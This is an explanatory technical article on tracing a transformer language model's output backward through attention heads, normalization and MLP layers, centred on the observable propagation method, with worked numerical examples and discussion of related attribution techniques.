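# Tracing a language model's output backward through attention heads and MLPs to find the feature behind it

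## Background: how an output can be traced back through a transformer

Tracing a language model's output backward is a technique of mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by working out their internal computations. A researcher picks one number from the output, such as how much higher the model scores " she" than " he" as the next word, and works back through the layers to a vector at some earlier point. The dot product of that vector with the model's internal state at that point measures how much the state raises or lowers the chosen number along one route through the model. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Observable Propagation* and called the vector a feature vector.

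### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Dunefsky and Cohan ran their experiments on GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of $d = 2{,}048$ numbers.

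Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect each other only through what they add to it. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every component. The model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the logits, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so (normalization aside, for now) the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component.

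The components come in two kinds. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a layer of GPT-Neo-1.3B has 16 of them. At position $i$, a head computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. They are never negative, they add up to one, and they fix how much the head reads from each position. To get them, the head multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and each $x_j$ by a key matrix $W_K$, takes the dot product of each query with each key, and applies a softmax to the results. Researchers refer to this half of the head as QK. The other half is the OV matrix, the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ of an output matrix and a value matrix, and it fixes what the head writes once it has read from a position. $W_{OV}$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, but in GPT-Neo-1.3B everything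 a head moves has to squeeze through 128 dimensions on the way, so each head responds to only a small part of the stream.

Elhage and colleagues found single heads that raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because the attention pattern determines how strongly the head attends to "keep", while the OV matrix determines which next words "keep" promotes, regardless of the preposition.

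The second kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream $x$ by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$, so its output is $W_{out}\, g(W_{in} x)$. The outputs of $g$ are the layer's neurons, and GPT-Neo-1.3B has 8,192 of them per layer.

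Before any component reads the stream, and once more before the unembedding, a normalization layer rescales the vector. The usual version, LayerNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Heads have names of the form layer::head, counting from zero, so 17::14 is head 14 of layer 17.

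### From a sum to a list of paths

A component's output depends on what earlier components wrote, so the sum over components can be broken down further. The smallest useful case is a model with two layers, one head in each, no MLPs and no normalization. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, work it through for a single token vector $x$, with each head reduced to its OV matrix. Write $W_0$ for the OV matrix of head 0::0 and $W_1$ for that of head 1::0. After the first layer the stream is $x + W_0 x$. The second head reads all of that and adds $W_1(x + W_0 x)$. Multiplying out gives

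$$W_U (I + W_1)(I + W_0)\,x = W_U x + W_U W_0 x + W_U W_1 x + W_U W_1 W_0 x .$$

Each of the four terms is a path from the embedding to the logits:

- $W_U x$ is the direct path, which skips both heads.
- $W_U W_0 x$ goes through head 0::0 only.
- $W_U W_1 x$ goes through head 1::0 only.
- $W_U W_1 W_0 x$ goes through 0::0 and then through 1::0, which reads what 0::0 wrote.

With a longer prompt, the attention patterns matter again. The direct path moves no information between positions, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). On the path through both heads, the attention patterns multiply, as the OV matrices do. For example, if each head reads from the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has a pattern and an OV matrix like any other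 head, although it isn't a separate component of the model.

Path expansion is exact in this small model, but the number of paths grows quickly with depth. GPT-Neo-1.3B has 384 heads, which form 70,656 pairs with one head in an earlier layer than the other. Counting chains of every length, and leaving out the MLPs, there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ paths. Most of them presumably matter very little. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the virtual heads from a two-layer model did not worsen the prediction loss much, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. Anyone tracing an output back therefore has to choose which paths to examine.

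### The identity behind the method

Suppose that a stretch of the model is linear, so that its output is $f(x) = Wx$, and that the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the output's entries, $n \cdot f(x)$, with the weights in a vector $n$. Then

$$n \cdot f(x) = n^T W x = (W^T n)^T x = (W^T n) \cdot x .$$

The vector $W^T n$ lives in the input space, and its dot product with any input gives the chosen output exactly. For a small case, take

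$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward computation gives $Wx = (8, 7)^T$, and the first entry minus the second is 1. The backward computation gives $W^T n = (1, -3)^T$, and its dot product with $x$ is $4 - 3 = 1$. From the backward vector, but not from the forward result, we can also see that for any $x$ the output rises with the first input and falls three times as fast with the second. If $f$ adds a constant vector $b$, the output shifts by $n \cdot b$ and the backward vector stays the same.

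For a language model, $n$ has one entry per vocabulary token. To study " she" against " he", a researcher puts 1 at " she", −1 at " he" and 0 everywhere else. Dunefsky and Cohan call a weighted sum of this kind an observable. Carried back along the fourth path of the two-layer model, it becomes

$$(W_U W_1 W_0)^T n = W_0^T W_1^T W_U^T n .$$

The factors appear in reverse order because the calculation starts at the logits and goes through head 1::0 before head 0::0. It uses only the model's weights and no input text.

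### Three places where the linearity fails

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the additive picture as schematic because real blocks also contain normalization, attention softmaxes and MLP nonlinearities. It keeps the picture because so many components add their outputs to one stream. The three omitted operations all break the additive identity, but in different ways.

Attention patterns depend on the input, so when $x$ changes, $A_{ij}$ changes too, and the head's output is no longer a fixed matrix times $x$. Elhage and colleagues handle this by running the model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and imposing them on the second. With the patterns frozen, an attention-only model without normalization is linear in its tokens. However, this doesn't show why the head attended where it did. The same paper illustrates the gap with induction heads. An induction head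 finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the identity of the previous token. The earlier head matters a great deal, but it acts through the later head's keys, so no product of OV matrices contains its influence. Dunefsky and Cohan accept this limitation, and their method covers only the OV side.

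Normalization is nearly linear. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can be folded into neighbouring weights. The division by $\sigma$ is nonlinear because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so each component's effect depends on the outputs of all the others. Holding $\sigma$ at the value it took on a given prompt makes the map linear for that prompt.

MLP layers are the hardest components to trace through. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they studied, but acknowledged that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP layer has no internal quantity that can be frozen as naturally as an attention pattern, so tracing through it requires replacing it with a linear approximation around a chosen input.

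### From direct logit attribution to observable propagation

The shortest backward step crosses only the unembedding. The vector $W_U^T n$ lies in the residual stream, and its dot product with a component's output gives that component's direct contribution to the observable. This method, called direct logit attribution, grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to the stream at intermediate layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues argued that, because the stream is only a sum, one should study its parts rather than the stream itself, multiplying out their weights to extend the linear analysis as far back through the model as possible. They didn't claim the mathematics was new, and Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths.

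Researchers still regularly use direct logit attribution. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, apply it to prompts where a user's instruction contradicts the system's. For each head, they add up the direct contributions from each instruction's tokens. They then select the heads where the user's tokens contribute more and rescale what those heads read. In one test with Llama-3.1-70B, the share of answers that obeyed the system instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0%.

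Attribution can mislead in two known ways, both of which carry over to longer traces. One comes from normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each head's attribution in GPT-2 Small with its direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the last normalization. Over 1,000 passages, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned with all its normalization replaced by a fixed linear map, the difference was zero. With $\sigma$ held fixed, attribution measures each head's contribution to the logit the model computed, while removing a head measures its causal effect. These need not agree, so I would not read the 49% as an arithmetic error in the attribution.

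The other comes from later components that undo earlier ones. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head, 0::2 in a four-layer model, whose output mostly vanishes from the residual stream two layers later. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers removed the output of 0::2 from the value inputs of those six heads, most of this erasure stopped. On a prompt where the model correctly prefers " bottom" to " top", direct logit attribution gives 0::2 a positive score, but the score stays the same when unrelated text replaces the head's input. Path expansion explains why following only the direct path from 0::2 to the logits gives the wrong picture of the head's role. That path is positive, but the paths through the layer-2 heads are negative and largely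 cancel it.

Dunefsky first described observable propagation in an online post, as work in progress. The first version of *Observable Propagation*, written with Arman Cohan, followed in December 2023, and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024. The earlier framework already included the paths, and the transpose identity is one line of linear algebra. *Observable Propagation* added the study of the vector at the end of a path in its own right, for any observable, and used linear approximation to extend the calculation through normalization and MLP layers.

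This gives the method a different aim from related techniques. Saliency maps estimate which input tokens mattered, commonly by taking the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding and reducing it to a single score per token. The mathematics is similar, since $W^T n$ is the gradient of $n \cdot Wx$ with respect to $x$, but a saliency map combines all paths and discards the direction. Circuit discovery is used to find which components mattered, typically by replacing a component's output with its value on another prompt and measuring the change. It can establish that head 17::14 is important without identifying what the head responds to in the residual stream.

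Probing is the method most similar to backward tracing, because it also produces a direction. A researcher collects activations with labels, such as sentences about women and sentences about men, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. This requires labelled data, which Dunefsky and Cohan wanted to avoid almost entirely, and the direction it finds may correlate with the label even if the model doesn't use it. A vector traced back from the logits is certainly one that the path reads, but it may not match any concept a person would recognise.

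## Choosing the output to explain and carrying it back through attention heads

A backward trace explains only the number it starts from, so the researcher has to pick that number first. Dunefsky and Cohan always start from an observable, $n \cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of logits at one token position and $n$ is a fixed vector of weights on those logits. The difference between two logits, which researchers were already routinely measuring, is one observable among many.

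### Four common choices

The simplest observable is a single logit, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. Its weakness comes from the softmax, which gives token $t$ the probability

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by $e^c$, so no probability changes. The logit of " she" could be 3 or 103 with exactly the same predictions. Under an observable, the shift has the effect

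$$n \cdot (z + c\mathbf{1}) = n \cdot z + c \sum_t n_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. The constant cancels whenever the weights in $n$ add up to zero. For a single logit they add up to one, so a component that raised every logit by 5 would get a score of 5 for " she" without making the word any more likely.

One repair is to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers compensate when researchers disable earlier ones, uses this centred logit for the model's most likely token. Another is to subtract the logit of one particular rival. Writing $Z$ for the sum at the bottom of the softmax, the log-probability of token $a$ is $z_a - \log Z$, and therefore

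$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (z_a - \log Z) - (z_b - \log Z) = z_a - z_b .$$

A logit difference thus equals the difference in log-probability. If it is 2, token $a$ is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as token $b$, whatever the logits of the other 50,000 tokens. A researcher can also compare one group of tokens with another.

| Observable | Weights in $n$ | Shift when every logit rises by $c$ | What it equals in terms of probabilities |
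|---|---|---|---|
| One logit | 1 at the token | $c$ | nothing fixed |
| Centred logit | 1 at the token, then minus $1/V$ at all $V$ tokens | 0 | log-probability minus its average over the vocabulary |
| Difference of two | 1 and −1 | 0 | log of the ratio of the two probabilities |
| Difference of equal groups | 1 at each token of one group, −1 at each of the other | 0 | summed log-probabilities of one group minus those of the other |

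The cancellation depends on the softmax. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. To show which tokens a component promotes, they subtract the second-largest score from every score, which doesn't change the softmax's output. They skip this step for models that decide on each token separately with a sigmoid, because subtracting a constant would change the output.

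A logit difference also leaves out anything that affects both tokens equally. Suppose a head detects that a pronoun should come next and raises the logits of " she" and " he" by the same amount. Its score on the difference between them is zero, which is appropriate for studying gender but would hide the head from a study of why the model produced a pronoun at all. The centred logit of " she" would include the head's effect, but mixed with everything else that favours the word.

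A difference between two groups of tokens adds up log-probabilities, so it does not compare the groups' total probabilities. Suppose the three tokens in one group have probabilities 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01, and the three in the other have 0.05 each. The first group is about twice as likely in total (0.32 against 0.15), but the observable is about −1.4 because the two rare tokens lower the first group's sum of log-probabilities. If the groups differ in size, the weights add up to zero only if the researcher averages within each group.

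Dunefsky and Cohan use five observables:

- " she" minus " he", after prompts such as "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't".
- " her" minus " him", after prompts such as "When it comes to [NAME], I gotta say, I really hate".
- " nurse", " teacher" and " secretary" minus " programmer", " engineer" and " doctor", after prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent".
- " Democrat" minus " Republican", after "[NAME] is a", with the names of 40 well-known politicians from each party.
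- "):" minus ") {", to separate Python from C.

Unlike the rest, the last of these observables is a stand-in for a property of the whole text, its programming language. A line that opens a function definition ends in "):" in Python and in ") {" in C, and Dunefsky and Cohan treat each ending as a single token. To tell the languages apart, they carry the observable back to a vector and take its dot product with the model's activations, averaged over all 128 tokens of a code snippet. They do not test whether the model predicts either ending. The method rests on their guess that the model's choice between the two endings depends on the language.

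Because every step is linear, the vector for a difference between two groups of tokens is the sum of the vectors for the first group minus the sum for the second. The vector's length also scales with the observable. The occupation observable contains three contrasts and the pronoun observable contains one, so it makes sense to divide the occupation observable by three before comparing the lengths of their vectors.

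### What a weighted sum of logits cannot express

Neither a probability nor a log-probability is a weighted sum of logits, because $\log Z$ is a nonlinear function of all the logits. A logit difference of 2.2 between " she" and " he" is consistent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but also with 0.0009 and 0.0001. Near a given prompt, the log-probability of token $t$ behaves like an observable whose weight on each token is minus the model's current probability for that token, plus 1 for $t$ itself. These weights change with the prompt, so there is no single vector to carry back for the whole task.

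This problem doesn't arise in models with only two possible outputs, because the difference between the two logits fixes both probabilities. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained such a model to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. The difference between the two classes' output weights gives a direction $v$ in the final layer. Konda carries this direction back through the last matrix of an MLP layer as $W_2^T v$, which gives a weight for how strongly each of the layer's 512 neurons pushes the decision toward one class or the other.

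*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), an attribution method that works from logits too, argues that starting from them also misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the negative name mover heads of GPT-2 Small, which lower the score of the name that should come next. This looks like a limit of that method more than of logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that described these heads, measured the difference between the logits of two names and found the negative name movers among the heads with the strongest direct effect on it. Because the difference is signed, these heads get negative scores. Logits and logit differences do miss competition from other tokens. A component that makes " she" less likely by raising the " they" logit changes neither the " she" logit nor the gap between " she" and " he".

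Answers of more than one token are harder to handle. The probability of " New York" is the probability of " New" times the probability of " York" given that " New" is already in the input, and the two factors come from logits at different positions. If two answers share their first token, the researcher can define the observable on the logits for the second. If they differ from the start, comparing them involves second tokens from two separate runs of the model, each with its own $Z$, so the normalizing terms no longer cancel. In practice, the observable then covers only the first token where the answers differ, which may be a poor guide when that token is a fragment of a word. A linear observable also cannot express which token ranks first or how evenly the model spreads its probability.

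### Through one attention head

Let $i$ be the position at which the model makes its prediction. A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the residual stream there. Leaving normalization to one side, its direct contribution to the observable is

$$n^T W_U \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(y \cdot x_j), \qquad y = (W_U W_{OV})^T n .$$

This $y$ is the head's feature vector for the observable, and it is the same at every position the head reads from. Only the activation $x_j$ and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ depend on the prompt. A token with a dot product of 10 and an attention weight of 0.01 contributes only 0.1, so a large dot product alone does not mean the token mattered.

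The computation takes three multiplications. Multiplying $n$ by $W_U^T$ turns the observable into a direction in the final residual stream. For " she" minus " he", this direction is the " she" row of $W_U$ minus the " he" row. Multiplying by $W_O^T$ then gives 128 numbers in GPT-Neo-1.3B, which measure how strongly each of the head's internal dimensions writes along that direction. Multiplying by $W_V^T$ expands these to 2,048 numbers, which form a direction that the head reads. Every vector traced through this head therefore lies in the same 128-dimensional subspace, regardless of the observable.

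Papers differ in how they write the matrices. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats activations as rows and defines the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$, the reverse of the order here. In that convention the backward vector is $W_{OV} W_U\, n$, with no transposes. Since $W_{OV}$ is square, a misplaced transpose gives a wrong vector without raising an error.

The same matrices also work forward. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested its name mover heads, which attend to a name and raise its logit, by multiplying a name's activation by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. The three name movers scored above 95% for copying the name, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This forward test shows how chosen inputs affect all the logits, while the backward vector gives the effect of any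 input on a single observable.

The starting direction can also come from a feature instead of the logits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) starts from a feature in a transcoder, which is trained to stand in for an MLP layer and computes its output from a small number of active features. The paper fixes the attention scores in the same way and carries the feature's input direction back through the OV matrix of an earlier head. Multiplying the result by the embedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that would activate the feature most through that head.

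### Through two heads in sequence

Now let an earlier head $h$ read from position $k$ and write at position $j$, and let a later head $h'$ read from $j$ and write at $i$. Write $W_h$ and $W_{h'}$ for their OV matrices, and $A$ and $A'$ for their attention patterns. What position $k$ contributes along this path is

$$\sum_j A'_{ij} A_{jk}\,(y \cdot x_k), \qquad y = (W_U W_{h'} W_h)^T n = W_h^T\, W_{h'}^T\, W_U^T n .$$

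Information can pass through several intermediate positions $j$, but the vector is the same for all of them, so only the attention weights have to be added up. For longer chains, Dunefsky and Cohan's algorithm applies one more transposed OV matrix for each additional head.

A residual stream with two dimensions is enough to follow the arithmetic. Take

$$W_U^T n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{h'} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

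The later head doubles the first entry and keeps the second, and the earlier head swaps the two. Going backward, the vector before the later head is $W_{h'}^T (1,-1)^T = (2,-1)^T$, and the vector before the earlier head is $W_h^T (2,-1)^T = (-1,2)^T$. Suppose the input at the start of the path is $(1,3)$, the earlier head attends to it with weight 0.8, and the later head attends to the earlier head's position with weight 0.5. The dot product of the input with $(-1,2)$ is $-1 + 6 = 5$, and the path's contribution is $5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 2.0$.

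In the forward direction, the earlier head swaps the entries of the input to get $(3,1)$ and scales them by 0.8, so it writes $(2.4, 0.8)$. The later head turns this into $(4.8, 0.8)$, scales it by 0.5 and writes $(2.4, 0.4)$. The first entry minus the second is again 2.0.

The intermediate vector $(2,-1)$ is the later head's feature vector. Its dot product with any earlier component's output gives that component's influence through this head, before multiplying by the attention weight of 0.5. A researcher can therefore reuse this vector for every path with the same ending.

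Both attention weights come from a run of the model. If the input changed to $(1,4)$, the formula would give $7 \times 0.4 = 2.8$, which would be correct only if the attention weights stayed the same.

### The error of projecting an early component directly

Multiplying an early component's output directly by the unembedding skips the intermediate heads and can give the wrong sign for its effect through them. If the input to the two heads above is changed to $(3,2)$, the earlier head writes $0.8 \times (2,3) = (1.6, 2.4)$. The dot product of this output with $(1,-1)$ is −0.8, so the head appears to lower the observable. But the later head transforms the same output into $0.5 \times (3.2, 2.4) = (1.6, 1.2)$, which raises the observable by 0.4.

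How to interpret the −0.8 depends on the token position where the earlier head writes. *The Hydra Effect* points out that only a component at the same position as the prediction can affect it directly, because effects from other positions have to pass through an attention head. If the earlier head writes at the final position, both paths contribute, for a total of −0.4. If it writes at an earlier token, such as the name in a pronoun prompt, the −0.8 applies to the model's prediction of the token after the name, and the pronoun prediction receives only the +0.4.

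In an appendix on the logit lens, Huang and colleagues multiply an MLP layer's output by the OV matrix of head 1::0 before the unembedding, because the output reaches the logits through that head. Projecting a component's output directly onto the vocabulary assumes that the component affects the logits mainly through a direct connection. When it doesn't, the resulting tokens reflect a side effect of the direct path, and the interpretation is, in their word, "illusory". They add that many studies still project outputs directly and justify it only by how plausible the resulting tokens look. *U-Space* (2026) describes the assumption mathematically as treating all the layers in between as the identity matrix.

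Large models also contain components of this kind. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. For one component, most of the total effect ran through later heads that raise the score of the correct answer's letter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares direct credit with the effect of removing components, and finds that direct credit is biased towards late layers. The later half of the model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the later half's 16 highest-ranked components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half's top 16.

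*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the sources of error in early heads' scores from least to most severe: the final normalization, later attention heads, and MLP layers. The final normalization has the least effect because it rescales all heads about equally within one prediction. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and so reverse the sign of its score. The paper treats the effect of later heads as linear and therefore correctable, which holds only while their attention patterns stay fixed.

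Direct projection can still be accurate for components that act directly on the logits. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared it with path patching for neurons in MLP layer 10, the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Path patching replaces the signal along one path with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output. On the direct paths from these neurons to the logits, the two methods gave nearly the same pattern and differed only in magnitude.

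Observable propagation avoids the error, but the researcher must first choose a path. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require that choice. The lens measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averages the resulting matrices over 1,000 prompts to get $J_\ell$. The vector for token $t$ is then $J_\ell^T W_U^T e_t$, where $e_t$ has a 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. This is the observable $e_t$ carried back through an average of all paths. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the same transposed form, including the scaling weights of the final normalization. $J_\ell$ also includes effects on attention patterns, though freezing those patterns gave qualitatively similar results.

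The Jacobian lens produces readable words in layers where the logit lens gives nonsense, though its output is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token. Because it averages over paths and prompts, it cannot isolate what one head passes to another, which a trace along a single path does.

### Grouped-query attention

GPT-Neo-1.3B gives each head its own query, key, value and output matrices. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that most current language models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their matrices to save memory. Dunefsky and Cohan argue that their method works unchanged on such models because grouping affects only the QK side of attention and the method uses only the OV side.

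Their conclusion is right, but their reason is wrong, because grouping also affects the OV matrix. *GQA* (2023) introduced the design, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. The value matrix is one of the two factors of the OV matrix. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) gives typical numbers: a model built on Llama 3 has 32 query heads per layer sharing 8 key-value pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 sharing 4.

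The method survives because the heads do not share their output matrices. *TransMLA* (2025) sets out the equations, in which each shared value head feeds several separate blocks of the output matrix, one per query head. If head $h$ belongs to group $g(h)$, its OV matrix and feature vector are

$$W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g(h)}, \qquad y_h = (W_V^{g(h)})^T (W_O^{h})^T W_U^T n .$$

*Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (Feng and Li, 2026) defines each head's operator in the same way, with a shared value factor and a separate output factor. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the derivation for a single head depends only on this matrix, so it doesn't matter that a neighbouring head uses the same $W_V$.

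Suppose two heads share the value matrix $W_V = (1 \;\; 0)$, which reads only the first entry of the stream. One head writes what it reads into the first entry, and the other writes it into the second. With $W_U^T n = (1,-1)^T$, their feature vectors are $(1,0)^T$ and $(-1,0)^T$, so the same input makes one head raise the observable and the other lower it.

Sharing does have two practical consequences. The first is that code has to pair each output block with the right value matrix. With 32 heads and 8 groups, heads 0 to 3 use the first value matrix, heads 4 to 7 the second, and so on. A wrong pairing has the right dimensions, so the code runs without an error, but the result describes a head that does not exist. Feng and Li used deliberate mismatches as a control when they looked for heads whose squared OV matrix is nearly a multiple of the original. In six models of 2.8 to 235 billion parameters,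 between 4% and 8% of heads met their threshold for this property, and none did after they swapped in a different value matrix from the same layer.

Sharing a value matrix also affects comparisons between heads. Feature vectors from one group all lie in the subspace that the matrix reads, so they tend to be more similar to each other than vectors from different groups are. The typical absolute cosine similarity between random directions is about 0.016 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, but about 0.09 within a shared subspace of 128 dimensions. A similarity of 0.1 or 0.2 is therefore less meaningful between heads in the same group than between heads that share nothing, though a similarity of 0.9 would still need some other explanation.

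## Carrying the output back through normalization and MLP layers

Once the attention patterns are fixed, an attention head is a matrix, and multiplying a vector by the transpose carries it back through the head. Normalization and MLP layers have no fixed matrix, so Dunefsky and Cohan use a first-order Taylor approximation for both. They pick an input $x_0$ and replace the layer $f$ with the linear approximation that matches its value and slopes there. To carry a vector $y$ back through the layer, they take the gradient of $y \cdot f(x)$ at $x_0$. For a linear layer that gradient is $W^T y$ everywhere, so the rule for heads is a special case. The choice of $x_0$ usually has little effect on the direction of the result for normalization, but it can change the result completely for an MLP.

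### The gradient of LayerNorm

Subtracting the mean from a vector is the same as multiplying it by $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, a projection that removes the component along the vector of all ones. The standard deviation is then $\sigma = \lVert Px \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of the learned weights $\gamma$, LayerNorm becomes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\;\Gamma\,\frac{Px}{\lVert Px \rVert} + \beta .$$

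The derivative of $v/\lVert v \rVert$ with respect to $v$ is $\frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert}\left(I - \frac{vv^T}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right)$. Setting $v = Px$, writing $u = Px/\lVert Px \rVert$ for the centred activation at unit length, and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,\big(y \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)\big) = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert Px \rVert}\; P\,(I - uu^T)\,\Gamma\, y .$$

From right to left, the backward step multiplies $y$ by the learned weights, removes the component along the current activation, removes the component along the all-ones vector, and divides by the activation's norm. The two projections are there because LayerNorm's output doesn't change when the same number is added to every entry of $x$ or when the centred vector is stretched, so the gradient has no component in either direction.

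Dunefsky and Cohan write $\Gamma$ in front of the projections, which gives the same vector only if the entries of $\gamma$ are nearly equal. They argue that this holds in GPT-Neo-1.3B, where the variance of the entries averages 0.0078, and they compare that variance with the typical size of the activations. The mean of $\gamma$ is a more relevant comparison. A variance of 0.0078 is a standard deviation of 0.088. Around a mean of 1, this would leave a random vector with a cosine of about 0.996 to its original direction, but around a mean of 0.3 the cosine would be about 0.96. The approximation is unnecessary, though, because $\gamma$ is known and multiplying by it takes almost no compute.

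### How far normalization turns a vector

Theorem 1 of *Observable Propagation* bounds the angle $\theta$ between $y$ and the gradient, leaving out the learned weights. If the entries of $y$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $d \ge 8$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] < 2\arccos\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{d-1}} .$$

The proof relies on a lemma that if $y$ has cosine $c$ with a direction, removing that direction leaves a vector whose cosine with $y$ is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so each of the two projections turns it by a small angle, and the factor of 2 comes from adding the two angles. For large $d$, the bound is close to $2/\sqrt{d-1}$.

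The paper gives the bound as 0.0442 radians, or 2.5 degrees, and the model's dimension as 512. These figures don't match, since a dimension of 512 would give a bound of 0.0885. The bound is correct for the model the paper used, GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has a dimension of 2,048, so the printed 512 looks like a slip.

Dunefsky and Cohan then compared vectors computed with and without the normalization layers:

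| Vector | Cosine similarity | Angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pronouns, traced back to 6::6 | 0.99779 | 0.0664 |
| Political party | 0.99900 | 0.0447 |
| C or Python | 0.99936 | 0.0358 |

The pronoun vector rotates the most, perhaps because its path runs through three heads and so crosses more normalization layers than the others. These are only three vectors from one model, but the sizes of their rotations agree with the theorem, even though vectors traced from trained weights are not drawn at random.

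The assumption of randomness can fail. By the same lemma, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the centred activation keeps a cosine of 0.995 with its original direction. At 0.5 it keeps 0.87, and at 0.9 it keeps only 0.44, a turn of 64 degrees. An alignment of 0.9 would be very unlikely for unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions. It is more plausible when the activation is dominated by what $y$ reads, such as when the final residual stream already points strongly towards the predicted token. The check is a single cosine, so it makes sense to compute it before ignoring a normalization layer.

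### A small turn that removes the whole contribution

Even when the direction barely changes, the dot product with the activation can. Take a stream of four dimensions with

$$x = (4, 2, 0, -2), \qquad y = (1, -1, 0, 0),$$

and no learned weights. The mean is 1, so $Px = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The normalized output, read along $y$, is $(3 - 1)/2.24 \approx 0.89$. If we hold $\sigma$ at this value, the backward vector is $(1, -1, 0, 0)/2.24$, and its dot product with $x$ is again 0.89.

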